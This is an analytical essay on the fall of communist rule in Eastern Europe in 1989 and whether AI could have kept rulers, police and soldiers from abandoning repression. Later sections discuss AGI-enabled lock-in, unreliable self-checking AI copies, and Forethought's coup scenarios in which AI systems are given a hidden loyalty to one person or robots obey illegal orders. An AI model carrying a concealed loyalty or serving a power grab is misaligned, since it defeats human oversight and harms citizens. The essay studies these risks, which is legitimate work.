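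In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,300 tanks from Eastern Europe within two years, without asking for anything in return. American intelligence analysts later estimated that half the Soviet tanks in the region would go. He had settled on the idea with a handful of advisers at the end of October and taken it through three Politburo meetings. The allies had no say, and Honecker, whose country the cuts affected most, heard about them three days before the speech. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, resigned, and by February Gorbachev had removed the Warsaw Pact's commander-in-chief and his main deputy. Some Politburo members warned that the allies would conclude that nobody was coming to help them, but Gorbachev accepted that risk.

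### The review of early 1989

On 24 January 1989 Vadim Zagladin, one of Gorbachev's aides, sent him a note about Soviet promises to give other states military assistance in "extreme circumstances". Some of these promises were in unpublished documents. Zagladin feared that these Cold War commitments might force the Soviet Union into actions that would undo its new foreign policy. He proposed reviewing all of them and telling the Americans the result in confidence.

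Gorbachev agreed to the review. On 25 March he received ten pages from the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and Vladimir Kamentsev, who ran the state commission for foreign economic relations. The three men concluded that the Warsaw Pact obliged its members to help one another only against attack from outside, that even then military help was not automatic, and that a crisis inside an allied country created no obligation.

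Moscow's treaties with East Germany and Czechoslovakia were an obstacle to ruling out force, because they contained clauses on defending "socialist gains" that both Soviet leaders and Western governments had always taken to cover internal threats. The ministers now declared the clauses too general to require military action. They advised against proposing new wording, since this might weaken the alliance and unsettle several allied governments. They also rejected Zagladin's idea of telling the Americans, because the Americans would inform their own allies, the news would reach Eastern Europe, and Moscow would appear to be conspiring behind its friends' backs.

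According to Kramer, the Politburo and the Defence Council, which dealt with military policy, then joined Gorbachev in deciding that the Soviet Union would not intervene even if the communist governments fell. This protected him at home, because the people who might have removed him for losing Eastern Europe had shared in the decision and could not easily use it against him.

The passages Kramer quotes from the March memorandum show only that the treaties did not require intervention, and a state with no duty to intervene may still choose to. His stronger claim, that the leaders ruled out force whatever happened, depends on his account of the wider deliberations and on the leaders' conduct over the following nine months, which fits the claim very well. Savranskaya, who disagrees with him about 1985, also finds that the leadership never seriously considered using force to keep the alliance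 together.

Moscow did not tell the client governments, even in confidence, that it would not use force to keep them in power, because it feared demoralising them. Secrecy let the bloc keep running for a while on a threat that Moscow had withdrawn. It also left the client governments unaware that they would have to survive on their own. With warning, they might have compromised earlier or cracked down while they still could.

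### Poland and Romania, August 1989

Poland's government was the first to learn that Moscow would not use force. Moscow accepted Solidarity's election victory in June, and the Polish interior ministry had to shelve its plans for martial law. In July Gorbachev told the Council of Europe in Strasbourg that any attempt to limit the sovereignty of other states, including "friends and allies", was impermissible. Late that month, as pressure grew for a government led by Solidarity, Jaruzelski publicly warned that neighbouring states would disapprove, hoping Moscow would back him up.

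Alexander Yakovlev, a close ally of Gorbachev's in the Politburo, quietly asked Solidarity whether it would honour Poland's obligations to the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union. Once he had its assurances, he announced that Moscow would accept any government the Poles formed. The Soviet leadership still expected Poland to remain an ally, but it had given up the veto over Poland's political system, the kind of control that had made Eastern Europe a Soviet sphere of influence.

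In the third week of August, Mieczysław Rakowski, the Polish party leader, tried to delay Mazowiecki's appointment by demanding more ministries than the two his party had already secured. Gorbachev took the matter to the Politburo, which unanimously supported a direct appeal to Rakowski. He then spent forty minutes on the telephone urging Rakowski to avoid a long confrontation, and Rakowski immediately dropped the demand. In 1981 the Soviet Politburo had vehemently pressed the same party to crush Solidarity. After Mazowiecki took office, Gorbachev sent the head of the KGB to Warsaw, where he praised the new prime minister and told the Polish communists to help him.

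On 19 August 1989, Ceaușescu appealed to the other communist parties for joint action to keep Solidarity out of government, arguing that the matter concerned every socialist country. His argument accurately restated the Brezhnev Doctrine, although he had refused to take part in the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. The Polish communists rejected his appeal. The Soviet Politburo then replied that the Polish party was the best judge of whether such action was worthwhile, and that Moscow would do nothing to infringe Poland's sovereignty.

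The Brezhnev Doctrine still had sincere supporters in Bucharest, East Berlin and Prague. None of them could enforce it beyond their own borders, so it lapsed when Moscow lost interest in enforcing it.

### Inability, cost and unwillingness

A great power may fail to rescue a client because it can't, because the rescue would be a greater burden than losing the client, or because its leaders refuse to use force even when they could bear that burden. If AI provided better weapons, it would help a power that is too weak, and if it made repression less burdensome, it would help one deterred by the burden, but neither would do much for leaders who don't want to repress.

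A lack of military capacity explains little of Moscow's restraint in 1989. The Soviet Union had about 380,000 troops in East Germany alone that autumn, and Kramer has no doubt that the army could still have enforced the Brezhnev Doctrine if Soviet leaders had been willing to shed blood. But Moscow had dealt with one country at a time in 1956 and 1968, whereas Shakhnazarov feared a crisis across the whole bloc. Occupying several countries at once would have been much harder, though an early and brutal intervention in one of them might have made intervening in the others unnecessary.

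The losses Gorbachev risked by using force explain more, but they depended on his own policies. He had himself created most of what he stood to lose: the reforms at home, the arms agreements, the trust of Western leaders and his hope of bringing the Soviet Union into a "common European home". Savranskaya argues that using force would have meant sacrificing everything he had achieved. A leader with no such project would have had much less to lose from the same invasion.

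Romania in December 1989 comes close to testing whether Gorbachev would use force when doing so would cause little political damage. Forces loyal to Ceaușescu fired at the Soviet embassy, and his secret police threatened to blow up nuclear power stations near the Soviet border. The American and other Western governments said they would welcome Soviet intervention. Gorbachev still did not seriously raise the option when the Politburo met to discuss the crisis, and fear of the Western reaction cannot explain his restraint. The military risks remained, however, and the case differs from rescuing a loyal ruler because intervention would have meant helping to remove a communist one.

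Gorbachev refused to use force to hold the client states, which he no longer saw as vital enough to justify it, but his refusal did not extend to the Soviet Union itself. Nichols recalls that Soviet troops entered Azerbaijan in 1990, officially to stop attacks on Armenians. Yazov later admitted that the aim was to crush separatists as a warning to the other Soviet republics. Early in 1991, troops moved against demonstrators in Lithuania and Latvia. Gorbachev had changed his view of which territory Moscow needed to defend, as well as which means of defending it were morally acceptable.

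### Material decline or new ideas

The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth would object that this gives too much weight to Gorbachev's outlook. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), they argue that Soviet foreign policy changed mainly because the Soviet Union was falling behind. It spent a much larger share of its economy on the military than the United States did, its economy was smaller, and its growth had slowed sharply. Isolation was also doing more economic harm, because Western companies increasingly spread research and production across several countries, and the Soviet bloc was largely excluded from these arrangements. On this view, "new thinking" spread because it suited a state that had to retrench, and many officials with no liberal sympathies accepted that policy had to change.

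Robert English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002). He accepts that decline created an opening for change but denies that it determined what kind. His earlier book, *Russia and the Idea of the West*, traced the new thinking to the 1950s and 1960s, when a generation of Soviet specialists began to read foreign writers, meet foreigners, and see their country's future as part of Europe's. Chernyaev and Shakhnazarov had both worked in Prague on an international communist journal that was unusually open to such contacts. These convictions predated the economic crisis, so they could not simply have been a response to it. English argues that without the people who held them, a declining Soviet Union could have muddled on or turned more aggressive.

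Both views can explain why a poorer country with a reformist leader retrenched, so the fact that retreat coincided with decline doesn't show which is right. Evidence of one cause operating without the other, or of different leaders responding differently to the same decline, would help distinguish them.

The timing of events helps only modestly in separating the effect of economic pressure from that of Gorbachev's changing politics. By Savranskaya's account, the Politburo first discussed the collapse of oil prices in July 1986, yet that November Gorbachev was still speaking hopefully of a "new stage" in cooperation with the allies. He began to treat the bloc as a burden in the first half of 1988. The bad news therefore came well before the change in policy, as Brooks and Wohlforth would expect, but the delay was long, and Gorbachev was changing his advisers and political aims in the meantime.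 Savranskaya gives weight to both causes.

The behaviour of other Soviet leaders is more informative. If decline left little choice, conservatives who saw the same figures should have accepted roughly the same policy. Yazov, who was no liberal, signed the March memorandum, which supports Brooks and Wohlforth's argument. Akhromeyev resigned over the troop cuts, but his complaint was that Gorbachev had demanded nothing from NATO in return. This suggests that a conservative leadership might also have cut its forces, while bargaining harder and keeping the right to intervene.

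Private papers could also help if they showed leaders rejecting an intervention they thought they could afford, or wanting one they thought they couldn't. Shakhnazarov's memorandum gives both practical and moral objections, but an adviser trying to persuade a sceptical Politburo would naturally stress the practical ones. Romania is again the best evidence, since Moscow declined to intervene there after the West had offered its approval. The leaders of Cuba and North Korea kept up repression at home through severe economic decline in the 1990s, though neither country had an empire to maintain.

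Material decline explains why the Soviet leadership wanted a cheaper bloc, and probably why so few of its members fought to keep the old one. It does not adequately explain why Gorbachev ruled out force even as a last resort. A leader concerned only with cost could have cut subsidies, withdrawn half the tanks and kept the rest as a threat. He could also have let the client governments use force themselves.

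### The change of leader as a weak point

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a change of leader is a recurring danger to the survival of totalitarian regimes. War destroyed Nazi Germany, but totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China gave way from within, after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors relaxed it. Caplan suggests that technology might remove this weakness, most obviously by extending the leader's life.

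If each new leader has a 90 percent chance of preserving the order and serves for ten years, the order has about a 35 percent chance of surviving a century, or ten successions, and roughly a one in 38,000 chance of surviving a thousand years, or a hundred successions. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, each successor would have to be more than 99.3 percent likely to preserve it. Real successions are not independent, since a careful leader can train and vet his heirs, but small risks still accumulate.

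Kramer thinks 1985 was such a moment. He names three older or harder-line Politburo members, Viktor Grishin, Grigory Romanov and Nikolai Tikhonov, who nearly outmanoeuvred Gorbachev, and he is certain that any of them would have used force if necessary. That certainty is hard to justify, since the events never happened, but his judgement of the men is plausible. But if one of them had won, it might not have postponed the problem for long, because Tikhonov was seventy-nine and Grishin seventy.

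Caplan's remedy of longer-lived leaders and the more ordinary remedy of choosing heirs carefully both assume that a leader's commitments don't change, but Gorbachev's did. An AI system that screened candidates in March 1985 for devotion to the bloc, with access to every speech and private conversation, would probably have passed him, because he wanted to strengthen the bloc and said so in private.

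A subtler test would have been to examine what a candidate's other plans might lead to. In 1975 the historian Adam Ulam told Radio Free Europe that he could not see how the East Europeans' claims to independence could be resisted if, in ten years' time, a leader emerged who was determined to do away with Stalin's legacy. A good forecasting system might have given the Politburo the same warning. But in 1985 Gorbachev did not yet think economic reform required much political liberalisation, so his plans would not have identified him as such a leader.

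Better advice could have helped Gorbachev in 1988. He never expected communist rule to dissolve, and hoped that reformed communist parties would keep popular support. Had an AI system convincingly shown him that they would lose, he might have slowed down. He might also have gone ahead, because a correct forecast would not have determined what he was willing to do. By August 1989 he preferred a stable government led by Solidarity to a communist one that he would have to defend by force.

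### Could AI hold a ruler to his purpose?

A ruler is free to stop using advice, surveillance and weapons. To prevent a leader like Gorbachev from dissolving the order, its founders would need something that kept working without his consent. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can, might make this possible. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursued almost any set of goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. They do not claim that anyone will build such institutions or that doing so would be a good idea.

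The argument for AI-enabled lock-in begins with the claim that people could preserve a detailed statement of their goals without loss. Digital information does not fade if someone keeps several copies and compares them. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong at a given point, two or more will be wrong there only about 0.03 percent of the time, and more copies reduce the error further. The obvious objection is that people can preserve a text perfectly and still decide that it no longer binds them. In 1989, three ministers decided that the clauses on "socialist gains" in the Soviet treaties with East Germany and Czechoslovakia required nothing, although the wording had not changed.

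Finnveden and his co-authors argue that the founders could preserve an interpreter as well as a text, such as an AI system that shares their goals or, if the technology ever exists, a computer emulation of a founder's brain. Later officials could consult it about cases nobody foresaw. This improves on a treaty, but it assumes that the founders agree with one another and that their judgement is sound outside the circumstances they knew. A faithful emulation of Gorbachev as he was in 1985 might, after seeing the same evidence, reach the conclusions he had reached by 1989.

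The argument also requires that developers can make AI systems pursue the goals they are given, which researchers call alignment. Nobody has shown how to guarantee alignment in systems as capable as these would have to be. A ruler might go ahead anyway, and if alignment failed, the institution he founded might preserve some other goal just as persistently.

The systems must also remain faithful over time. Human officials age, quarrel and die, while an AI system can be copied exactly, restored to an earlier state and set to check other copies of itself. But identical copies are likely to share the same flaw, so these checks are less reliable than they would be if errors were independent. A thousand copies may all make the same mistake and fail to report it. Restoring an old version also discards whatever the system has learned since, while if it keeps learning, its goals may drift. Using different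 designs and testing each update would reduce these dangers, but would require trusting more people or systems.

The institution must then be strong enough that no outsider can overturn it. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to establish and arm such an institution. A single bloc with powerful rivals would not meet that condition, even if its AI systems reliably followed their instructions.

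Even if all this worked, someone would have to hand over power and give up the ability to take it back, and the Soviet case suggests why a ruler might refuse. Suppose Brezhnev had had an AI system that could detect a threat to communist rule and order a military response. If he had kept the authority to overrule it, Gorbachev would have inherited that authority and used it. Without that authority, Brezhnev could have seen the system send troops into Poland in 1981 while he was still hesitating. Rulers tend to value their freedom of action, most of all in a crisis, and Zagladin complained in January 1989 that old promises restricted the Soviet leadership's freedom.

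A ruler might still surrender control to an automated system if he feared his successors more than he feared the system. He could also do this gradually, by letting it take over routine decisions until nobody in government knew how to run the sphere of influence without it. His successors would formally keep the power to stop the system but might not dare to use it. This seems a more likely route to lock-in than a single irrevocable act, because no ruler would have to decide to bind himself.

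### Repression before the crisis

AI could also spare a leader like Gorbachev the decision he dreaded, whether to send an army against large crowds. He refused to do so, and the killings in Beijing in June 1989 strengthened his resolve. But he might not have objected to a government quietly detaining forty organisers before any crowd formed, since he had defended martial law in Poland as late as 1986. With AI-enabled surveillance, a client government might break up an opposition movement through dismissals, travel bans and brief arrests, none of them shocking enough to require a decision in Moscow.

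This would have mattered in East Germany, whose leaders believed they needed at least Soviet acquiescence for a large, violent crackdown. They would not have needed it for a small, silent one. The decision would have passed from Moscow, which was reluctant, to the East German leaders, who were willing, and Moscow could have tolerated much that it would never have ordered.

It would have helped much less in Poland, where the government already knew who led Solidarity and had chosen to negotiate with them because repression had not solved its problems. Gorbachev was encouraging those negotiations. By 1988 he wanted visible political change in the bloc, and a tool that made such change easier to prevent would mainly have helped the leaders he hoped to see replaced. He could have told them to stop using it, particularly if they depended on Soviet equipment.

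AI would therefore make this kind of failure less likely as long as a ruler controlled the technology. Early repression would mean he less often had to choose between a massacre and a retreat, and better forecasts would help him avoid some accidental retreats. He could still let the sphere of influence go if he no longer wanted to hold it. But if he or an earlier ruler had handed enforcement to systems that nobody could overrule, keeping the sphere would depend on whoever set the systems' goals and on how reliable the systems were.

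## Local leaders, police and soldiers who did not repress

Once Moscow had ruled out using its own army, communist rule in each country depended on the client government and its police and soldiers, to whom Moscow had long delegated the work of maintaining it. The government had to want to stay in power and be willing to use force to do so, and the police and soldiers had to obey. In 1989 both groups failed to do their part. AI would affect the two groups differently, because machines can replace police much more easily than they can replace a government.

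Enforcers may hold back because they refuse an order, because they never receive one, or because they decide that their rulers are finished and not worth the risk. A machine that never refused orders would remove the first cause but not the second, since it would not act without an order. Whether it kept serving a ruler who was about to fall would depend on who else could command it.

### Hungary opens its border

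East Germany could keep its citizens in only as long as its allies guarded their own borders. East Germans could take holidays in Hungary, where only a fence and Hungarian guards separated them from Austria. In early May 1989 Hungary began to take down the barbed wire. Hertle's *The Fall of the Wall*, which draws on East German archives and about 200 interviews, describes how East Germans learned of this from the media and set off for Hungary when the summer holidays began. Others occupied the West German embassies in Prague and Budapest.

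On 12 June Hungary began to apply the Geneva Convention on refugees, which gave it a legal argument for not sending East Germans home. It then made a secret agreement with West Germany, and on 10 September opened its border to them. In return, West Germany gave Hungary a credit of 500 million Deutschmarks and promised to cover any losses if East Germany retaliated. Tens of thousands left within weeks, the largest wave of departures since the Wall was built in 1961.

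Hertle calls this exodus a necessary precondition for that autumn's new opposition groups and mass demonstrations. "Necessary" may be too strong, since Leipzig's churches had attracted dissenters throughout the 1980s, but the big marches did follow within a month. East Germany's leaders could either reform or seal the borders with Czechoslovakia and Poland and suppress the protests at home. On 3 October they closed the Czechoslovak border to anyone without a visa. Four weeks later the threat of strikes in southern East Germany made them reopen it, and East Germans again filled the West German embassy in Prague.

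The Czechoslovak leaders were among the most orthodox in the bloc, but they did not want the East German refugees either. They pressed the East German government to let its citizens travel directly from Czechoslovakia to West Germany, which it did from 4 November. About 50,000 left by this route in the first few days, and the Czechoslovak leaders then told the East German government to solve its own problems.

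East Germany had no authority to order Hungary or Czechoslovakia to hold the refugees, so neither disobeyed an order by letting them leave. Only Moscow could have made them hold the refugees, and it did not. Hungary's reformers valued Western credit and goodwill above an ally's stability, while Czechoslovakia's hard-liners saw the refugees as a nuisance and wanted them gone. Both added to the East German government's problems, though the Czechoslovak leaders did not want to weaken the bloc.

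### Did the establishments bring themselves down?

Hungary's choice is easier to understand if its communists had already given up on their own system. The historians Kotkin and Gross argue in *Uncivil Society* that something like this happened across the bloc. They reject the popular account that "civil society", meaning citizens who organise independently of the state, defeated the communists, because organised opposition barely existed outside Poland. At the start of 1989 the Czechoslovak security service counted no more than 500 active dissidents, with a core of about 60. But the communist establishment was large and well organised. It included party officials, state functionaries, army officers, political police and privileged intellectuals. Together with their families, these groups made up perhaps 5 to 7 percent of the population.

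Kotkin and Gross argue that the communist establishments brought down their own system. They had misruled for decades, and when Gorbachev changed the rules they either gave in or held out until a "political bank run" forced them from power. In a bank run, depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same, and a bank that looked sound can close the next day. The analogy explains how a few hundred dissidents could be followed within months by a general strike of about a million people, like the one in Czechoslovakia in November 1989.

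Kotkin and Gross also explain why such powerful people were so helpless. Officials liked to appoint subordinates too weak to threaten them, and those subordinates did the same, so incompetence spread down the hierarchy. Members of the elite suspected that their own side was eavesdropping on them and often avoided one another's company. Officials also had no ordinary way to settle the everyday disputes that, as Bunce observed, turned into complaints about the party.

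Hungary fits the argument best. Some of its communist officials hoped to become property owners, and more had come to prefer a multiparty system. Party reformers helped strengthen the weak opposition, partly because they needed someone to negotiate with. The talks took three months and 300 sessions, with few street protests.

East Germany's leaders gave way after the crowds had appeared. The Politburo removed Honecker little more than a week after the great Leipzig march of 9 October. The government resigned on 7 November and the Politburo the next day. As Hertle observes, these departures weakened the party further, because its appointments rested on personal loyalty and there was no time to build new ties. None of the leaders had planned to give up power. In Poland, as Kotkin and Gross acknowledge, the regime faced an organised opposition with millions of members.

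The establishments' collapse is also hard to treat as a separate cause. Kramer attributes the hard-liners' loss of will to their discovery that Soviet troops would not come. If he is right, the loss of will in East Berlin was largely a result of Moscow's decision, and treating the two as independent causes would partly double-count Moscow's influence. Hungary's reformers are better evidence for Kotkin and Gross, because their aims had changed as well as their prospects.

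### What AI could do for a client government

AI might have helped leaders who wanted to stay in power but doubted they could. East Germany's leaders would have been bolder if they had trusted their police, and reliable machines might have given them that confidence. They would still have had to decide what the machines should do, and after decades of promoting timid subordinates, they might have decided badly.

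AI-enabled control would have done little to keep Hungary obedient to Moscow. A Hungarian government with an automated border fence could have opened it on 10 September as easily as it opened the old one. AI might have helped Moscow discover Hungary's secret agreement with West Germany in advance, but Moscow would still have had to act on that knowledge.

East Germany had already tried a crude form of automated enforcement. From the early 1970s, it equipped parts of its fence along the West German border with devices that fired metal fragments when somebody touched a wire. No guard had to decide to shoot, so none could refuse. But the devices stayed in place only as long as the government found them useful, and it had removed them by the end of 1984, during the period when it was receiving billion-mark loans from West Germany.

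AI therefore makes client governments less likely to fall when their leaders are willing to repress but doubt they have the means, but it doesn't help when those leaders no longer want to preserve the order. The patron could take the choice away from its clients by operating the AI systems directly. The order would then be vulnerable to the patron's own loss of will, and the clients' dependence on the patron would create other problems.

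### Leipzig, 9 October

On 2 October, a week before the decisive march in Leipzig, the city's police did as their superiors wished and met a crowd of up to 20,000 with shields, batons and dogs. *October 2, 1989*, an account by Leipzig's Museum in der Runden Ecke, calls this the most brutal use of force in the city until then. A general unwillingness to hit people therefore does not explain why the forces held back seven days later.

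The preparations for 9 October, which Hertle reconstructs in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, were much larger. On 8 October Honecker instructed the regional party leaders to prevent any further "riots". Erich Mielke, who ran the secret police, the Stasi, told his men to carry their pistols at all times and to keep reserves ready for offensive action. The regional police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, already had a plan, approved by the interior ministry, to keep any crowd from gathering. Under the plan he had about 8,000 men from the police, the Stasi, the army and the factory militia. Another 5,000 party members and state employees were to argue with the demonstrators. If a march formed anyway, the forces were to split it up, surround each part and arrest the leaders.

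Schneider (1990), in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, recalls that armoured trucks stood ready in the police yard, their drivers armed with submachine guns and sixty rounds each. Hospitals had set aside extra beds and blood. On 6 October the local newspaper had published a letter, arranged by the authorities, in which a militia commander threatened to defend the state with weapons if necessary. The exhibition website *9 October in Leipzig* reproduces part of the letter.

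Police commanders had expected up to 50,000 people, and more than 70,000 came. Officials at the interior ministry in Berlin watched on a live, silent television link as tens of thousands appeared from every direction within 15 minutes. The march set off between 6.15 and 6.30 pm. At 6.35 Straßenburg asked the interior minister, Friedrich Dickel, to let his men protect themselves instead of attacking, and Dickel agreed. The ministry's chief of staff saw no way to force so many people off the ring road.

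Helmut Hackenberg, the acting regional party leader, then ordered the forces to act only if the marchers attacked them. He had telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether to break up the march at the main railway station as planned. When Krenz called back, the march had already passed the station.

In Hertle's account, Berlin had ordered the police in Leipzig to prevent the march. The local commander judged this impossible once he saw the crowd and obtained a minister's permission to stop trying, while a more powerful man did not answer a further question in time. This account is clearer than the common explanation that the forces held back because no order came from Berlin, though that explanation has some truth in it. In Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, Hackenberg cannot reach Honecker by telephone and revokes the order to intervene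 on his own authority. Nobody has established that there was also a special order to shoot, so the story that Krenz disobeyed one is unproven.

Elsewhere in the city, some local party officials really were insubordinate. That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur called three local party secretaries to his home and warned that shooting into the crowd could start a civil war, as the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported two months later. The three secretaries, a theologian, a cabaret artist and Masur issued a joint appeal for calm. Bierbach (2019) notes in *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany* that the secretaries had not cleared it with Berlin. The appeal probably helped to keep the marchers peaceful, which removed the obvious pretext for an attack.

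Some of the militia had also refused by not turning up, which was the safest way open to them. Only one of the battalions that the authorities called out arrived at full strength. Five companies had between 40 and 58 percent of their men, and their other men had stayed at home or joined the other side. The militiamen were part-time fighters from local factories and might well have met their workmates in the crowd. The German title of Hertle's article comes from a report on the mood of the Leipzig police the next day. It means that police methods could no longer deal with this phenomenon.

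The size of the crowd is a better explanation than Soviet advice for why the security forces let the march go ahead. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, suggests that they followed Soviet advice not to use force. Soviet attitudes may have made everyone more cautious, but they cannot explain why the plan to stop the march was still in effect at six o'clock that evening.

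The East German leadership soon made the retreat official policy. According to a participant's account in RotFuchs (2015), a partisan left-wing journal, Krenz and other officials flew to Leipzig on 13 October, expecting 120,000 to 150,000 marchers the following Monday. A new order in Honecker's name then allowed the police to use active force only against violence.

### The Berlin crossing, 9 November

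At the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin a month later, the men on duty had standing rules but no instructions for the situation they faced. The officials who drafted the new travel regulation had meant it to take effect the next morning, and it still required travellers to have passports and visas. But Günter Schabowski, the party's spokesman that day, had not read the text properly and told a live press conference that it applied immediately. Television reports then brought growing crowds to the crossings.

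The guards telephoned their superiors but reached deputies, or deputies of deputies. The party's Central Committee was still in session, and its senior members did not know what had happened until 8.45. The guards told people to come back the next day. Then, to relieve the pressure, they let some people through and stamped their identity cards as invalid, which stripped them of their citizenship without their knowledge. The crowd saw others crossing and pushed harder. According to Hertle, at 11.30 the guards feared for their lives, stopped all controls and raised the barriers. Most of the other inner-city crossings had opened by midnight.

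Accounts differ over how far Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport control, disobeyed. A 2014 radio report on KALW's website presents him as defying his superiors, though Jäger himself insists that the crowd left him no alternative. ABC News' *The Man Who Opened the Berlin Wall* (2009) reports that he asked for guidance and got none. According to Time's *Nov. 9, 1989*, he shouted at his men, "What shall I do? Order you to shoot?" He broke the rule that nobody could leave without permission, but he did so after his superiors had failed to tell him how to enforce it against some 20,000 people.

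This was mostly a failure of command. Nobody at the crossing had judged the communist state lost, and Jäger had guarded the Wall for all 28 years of its existence. The decision was also not entirely his. At midday on 10 November the leadership put elite army units on higher alert and called the whole Stasi to duty. These forces had not been overrun, and the leadership had a chance to close the border again with them, but it did not use them.

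### The Romanian army changes sides

Romanian soldiers obeyed at first. In mid-December the secret police, the Securitate, tried to evict László Tőkés, a Protestant pastor, from his home in Timișoara, and a crowd gathered to protect him. On Ceaușescu's personal order, army and interior ministry troops attacked the demonstrators, and regular soldiers fired on them near the cathedral. By 20 December the defence minister, Vasile Milea, had ordered his men to stop firing. The soldiers withdrew their tanks, some fraternised with the crowd, and the demonstrators held the city.

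Ceaușescu returned from a visit to Iran and called a mass rally in Bucharest on 21 December, which turned into a revolt. His forces shot at demonstrators that night, but on the morning of 22 December the army in the capital joined the demonstrators. Ivanes concludes in *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* that the army had repressed reluctantly until it realised that nobody could save the regime. That makes Romania the clearest case of enforcers who changed sides because they thought the regime would fall, though Milea's ceasefire in Timișoara came before the outcome in Bucharest was certain.

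Much about those days remains obscure. Some second- and third-rank party officials had been plotting against Ceaușescu with retired generals and Securitate officers, and they took control once the popular revolt had driven him out. The president of the parliamentary commission that investigated the events concluded that there had been both a revolution from below and a coup from above, unconnected to each other. The killing continued after the army changed sides. Most of the 1,104 people in the official death count that Kotkin and Gross cite died after 22 December, in confused fighting between soldiers and gunmen whom people took for Ceaușescu's loyalists.

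If machines had been available to carry out the repression, the absence of militiamen in Leipzig would not have mattered, and the shooting in Romania might have continued after the soldiers stopped. But machines could not have given the guards in Berlin the clear decision they were waiting for.

### How many machines are enough

A hypothetical example shows why partial automation can matter either very little or a great deal. Suppose a regime has ten units and needs six to disperse a crowd. Three will refuse whatever the others do. Each of the other seven will obey unless at least three others have refused, because refusing is safer once others have done it. Without machines, the three refusals lead the other seven to refuse too, leaving the regime with no units. The regime can replace some of the units with machines that never refuse.

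| Units the regime replaces | Human units that still obey | Total available |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Five of the seven followers | 0 | 5 |
| One firm refuser | 7 | 8 |
| One firm refuser and four followers | 3 | 8 |
| Any six | 0 or more | At least 6 |

A single machine can save the regime if it replaces someone who would have started the refusals. Otherwise, even five machines can leave the regime one unit short. A ruler will often not know whom to replace, because people with doubts have good reason to hide them. He may also give his first machines to the units he trusts most, which would be the wrong choice here. With six machines he does not need to know, because he can disperse the crowd even if every human refuses.

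That holds only if he still needs just six units. The Leipzig police planned for 50,000 people and faced over 70,000. If the force a regime needs grows in proportion to the crowd, a task that needed six units would now need nine, and human refusal would matter again. The protests also spread. In the week to 4 November, the Stasi recorded 210 demonstrations with about 1.4 million participants. Leipzig had roughly one enforcer for every nine marchers, which proved too few. Even matching that ratio would have required about 160,000 enforcers if all those people had marched on one evening.

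Machines can also all fail at once, a weakness the table leaves out. Suppose a regime has ten machines, each with a 5 percent chance of failing on the day. If the failures are independent, the chance of having fewer than six left is about one in 16,000. If all ten run the same software and a single fault disables them together, the chance is one in twenty, and buying more machines does not reduce it. Human soldiers can also fail together, but usually because they see others hesitate, which takes time and gives a commander some warning.

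### The argument that rulers could replace their supporters

Roberts (1991), in *Civil Resistance in the East European and Soviet Revolutions*, considers whether 1989 confirmed the old idea that every government depends on its people's cooperation and must fall when they withdraw it. He warns against too simple a conclusion. Unarmed movements had failed in Burma in 1988 and in Beijing in June 1989, where soldiers fired on them. A ruler can apparently survive for some time without the cooperation of most citizens if he keeps that of his soldiers. Replacing soldiers with AI would therefore be an important change.

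Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could free rulers from depending on people who might refuse their orders. Until now even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, and what they could do has been limited because such people are reluctant to carry out illegal or cruel orders. AI systems that surpass the best human experts and can control robots capable of physical work could take over all these roles. If the people in charge of the systems made them loyal to one person, that person could give orders that human subordinates would have refused, and after taking power could replace even the allies who had helped.

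Such loyalty could arise without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. Officials train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but do not specify which takes priority when they conflict. Some of the robots later follow an illegal order. In another scenario, the head of an AI company has the company's AI systems build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, which are eventually used by the armed forces. A coup would not require a fully automated army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other units did not intervene.

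Forethought acknowledges that the argument depends on AI being far more capable than the systems of 2025 and on armies and governments deploying it widely. Systems would not be slavishly loyal by default, since lawyers, legislators and the public would press for limits. Researchers also disagree about when, or whether, AI might reach this level.

Seizing a government and holding down a population are different tasks. Conspirators who take a capital can win in a night if everyone else waits to see what happens. East Germany's leaders already held the capital but faced marches in small towns and large cities, week after week. Suppressing those marches could require many more machines than a coup, and the machines would have to search, arrest and guard people as well as frighten them. But a ruler known to have obedient machines might face fewer marches.

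### Where automation stands in 2026

Police and armies in 2026 have automated parts of this work but still rely heavily on people for the use of force. Police use AI mainly to identify and track people, for example by face recognition and analysis of camera footage, while officers generally make the arrests and stand in front of crowds. Armies have gone further. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones on a huge scale. Human pilots fly most of them, but some can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target. Destroying a vehicle from the air is a much narrower task than clearing a square full of people or deciding whom to let through a gate.

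Human operators therefore still affect the outcome, and each has more leverage than the people he replaces, like the engineers in a partly automated economy. But distance might make it easier to obey, because an operator in another city would not recognise workmates in the crowd, as a Leipzig militiaman might have, and the marchers could not talk to him.

### What obedient machines would still need

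Fully autonomous machines could attack without an operator's decision, but people would still have to maintain them unless machines did that work too. The machines would need power, spare parts and secure communications, all of which would be harder to sustain during long deployments. Technicians who opposed the regime would have less chance to stop an attack in progress than a soldier holding a gun, but over several weeks they could do a lot to hinder the machines by letting repairs fall behind.

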